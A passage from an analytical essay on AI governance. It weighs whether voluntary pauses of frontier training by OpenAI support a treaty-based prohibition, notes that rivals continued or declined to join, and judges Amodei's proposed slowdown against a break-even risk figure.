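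This evidence is much weaker for the prohibition. OpenAI could restart its training because it had stopped voluntarily and didn't need any outside body to agree. Governments that had signed a treaty and built an inspection system couldn't reverse their decision so easily.

OpenAI's pauses also didn't stop its rivals. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Bostrom considers a solo pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, so no developer could gain a year or two by pausing alone. Amodei's proposal therefore needs the rest of the industry to take part, and probably other countries too.

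That cooperation is far from certain. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump vowed at the end of September never to "stifle" AI. The United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November, but talks are a long way from a shared limit on development.

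The parts of Amodei's proposal therefore need to be judged separately. If one company pauses while the others carry on, advanced AI will arrive at almost the same time, so few lives would be lost to the delay, but the pause may also do little to reduce the risk. The same is true of evaluators who don't slow a company down, and they need to do only a little good to be worthwhile. The break-even figure of 0.75 points a year applies to the coordinated slowdown, because only that would make everyone wait.
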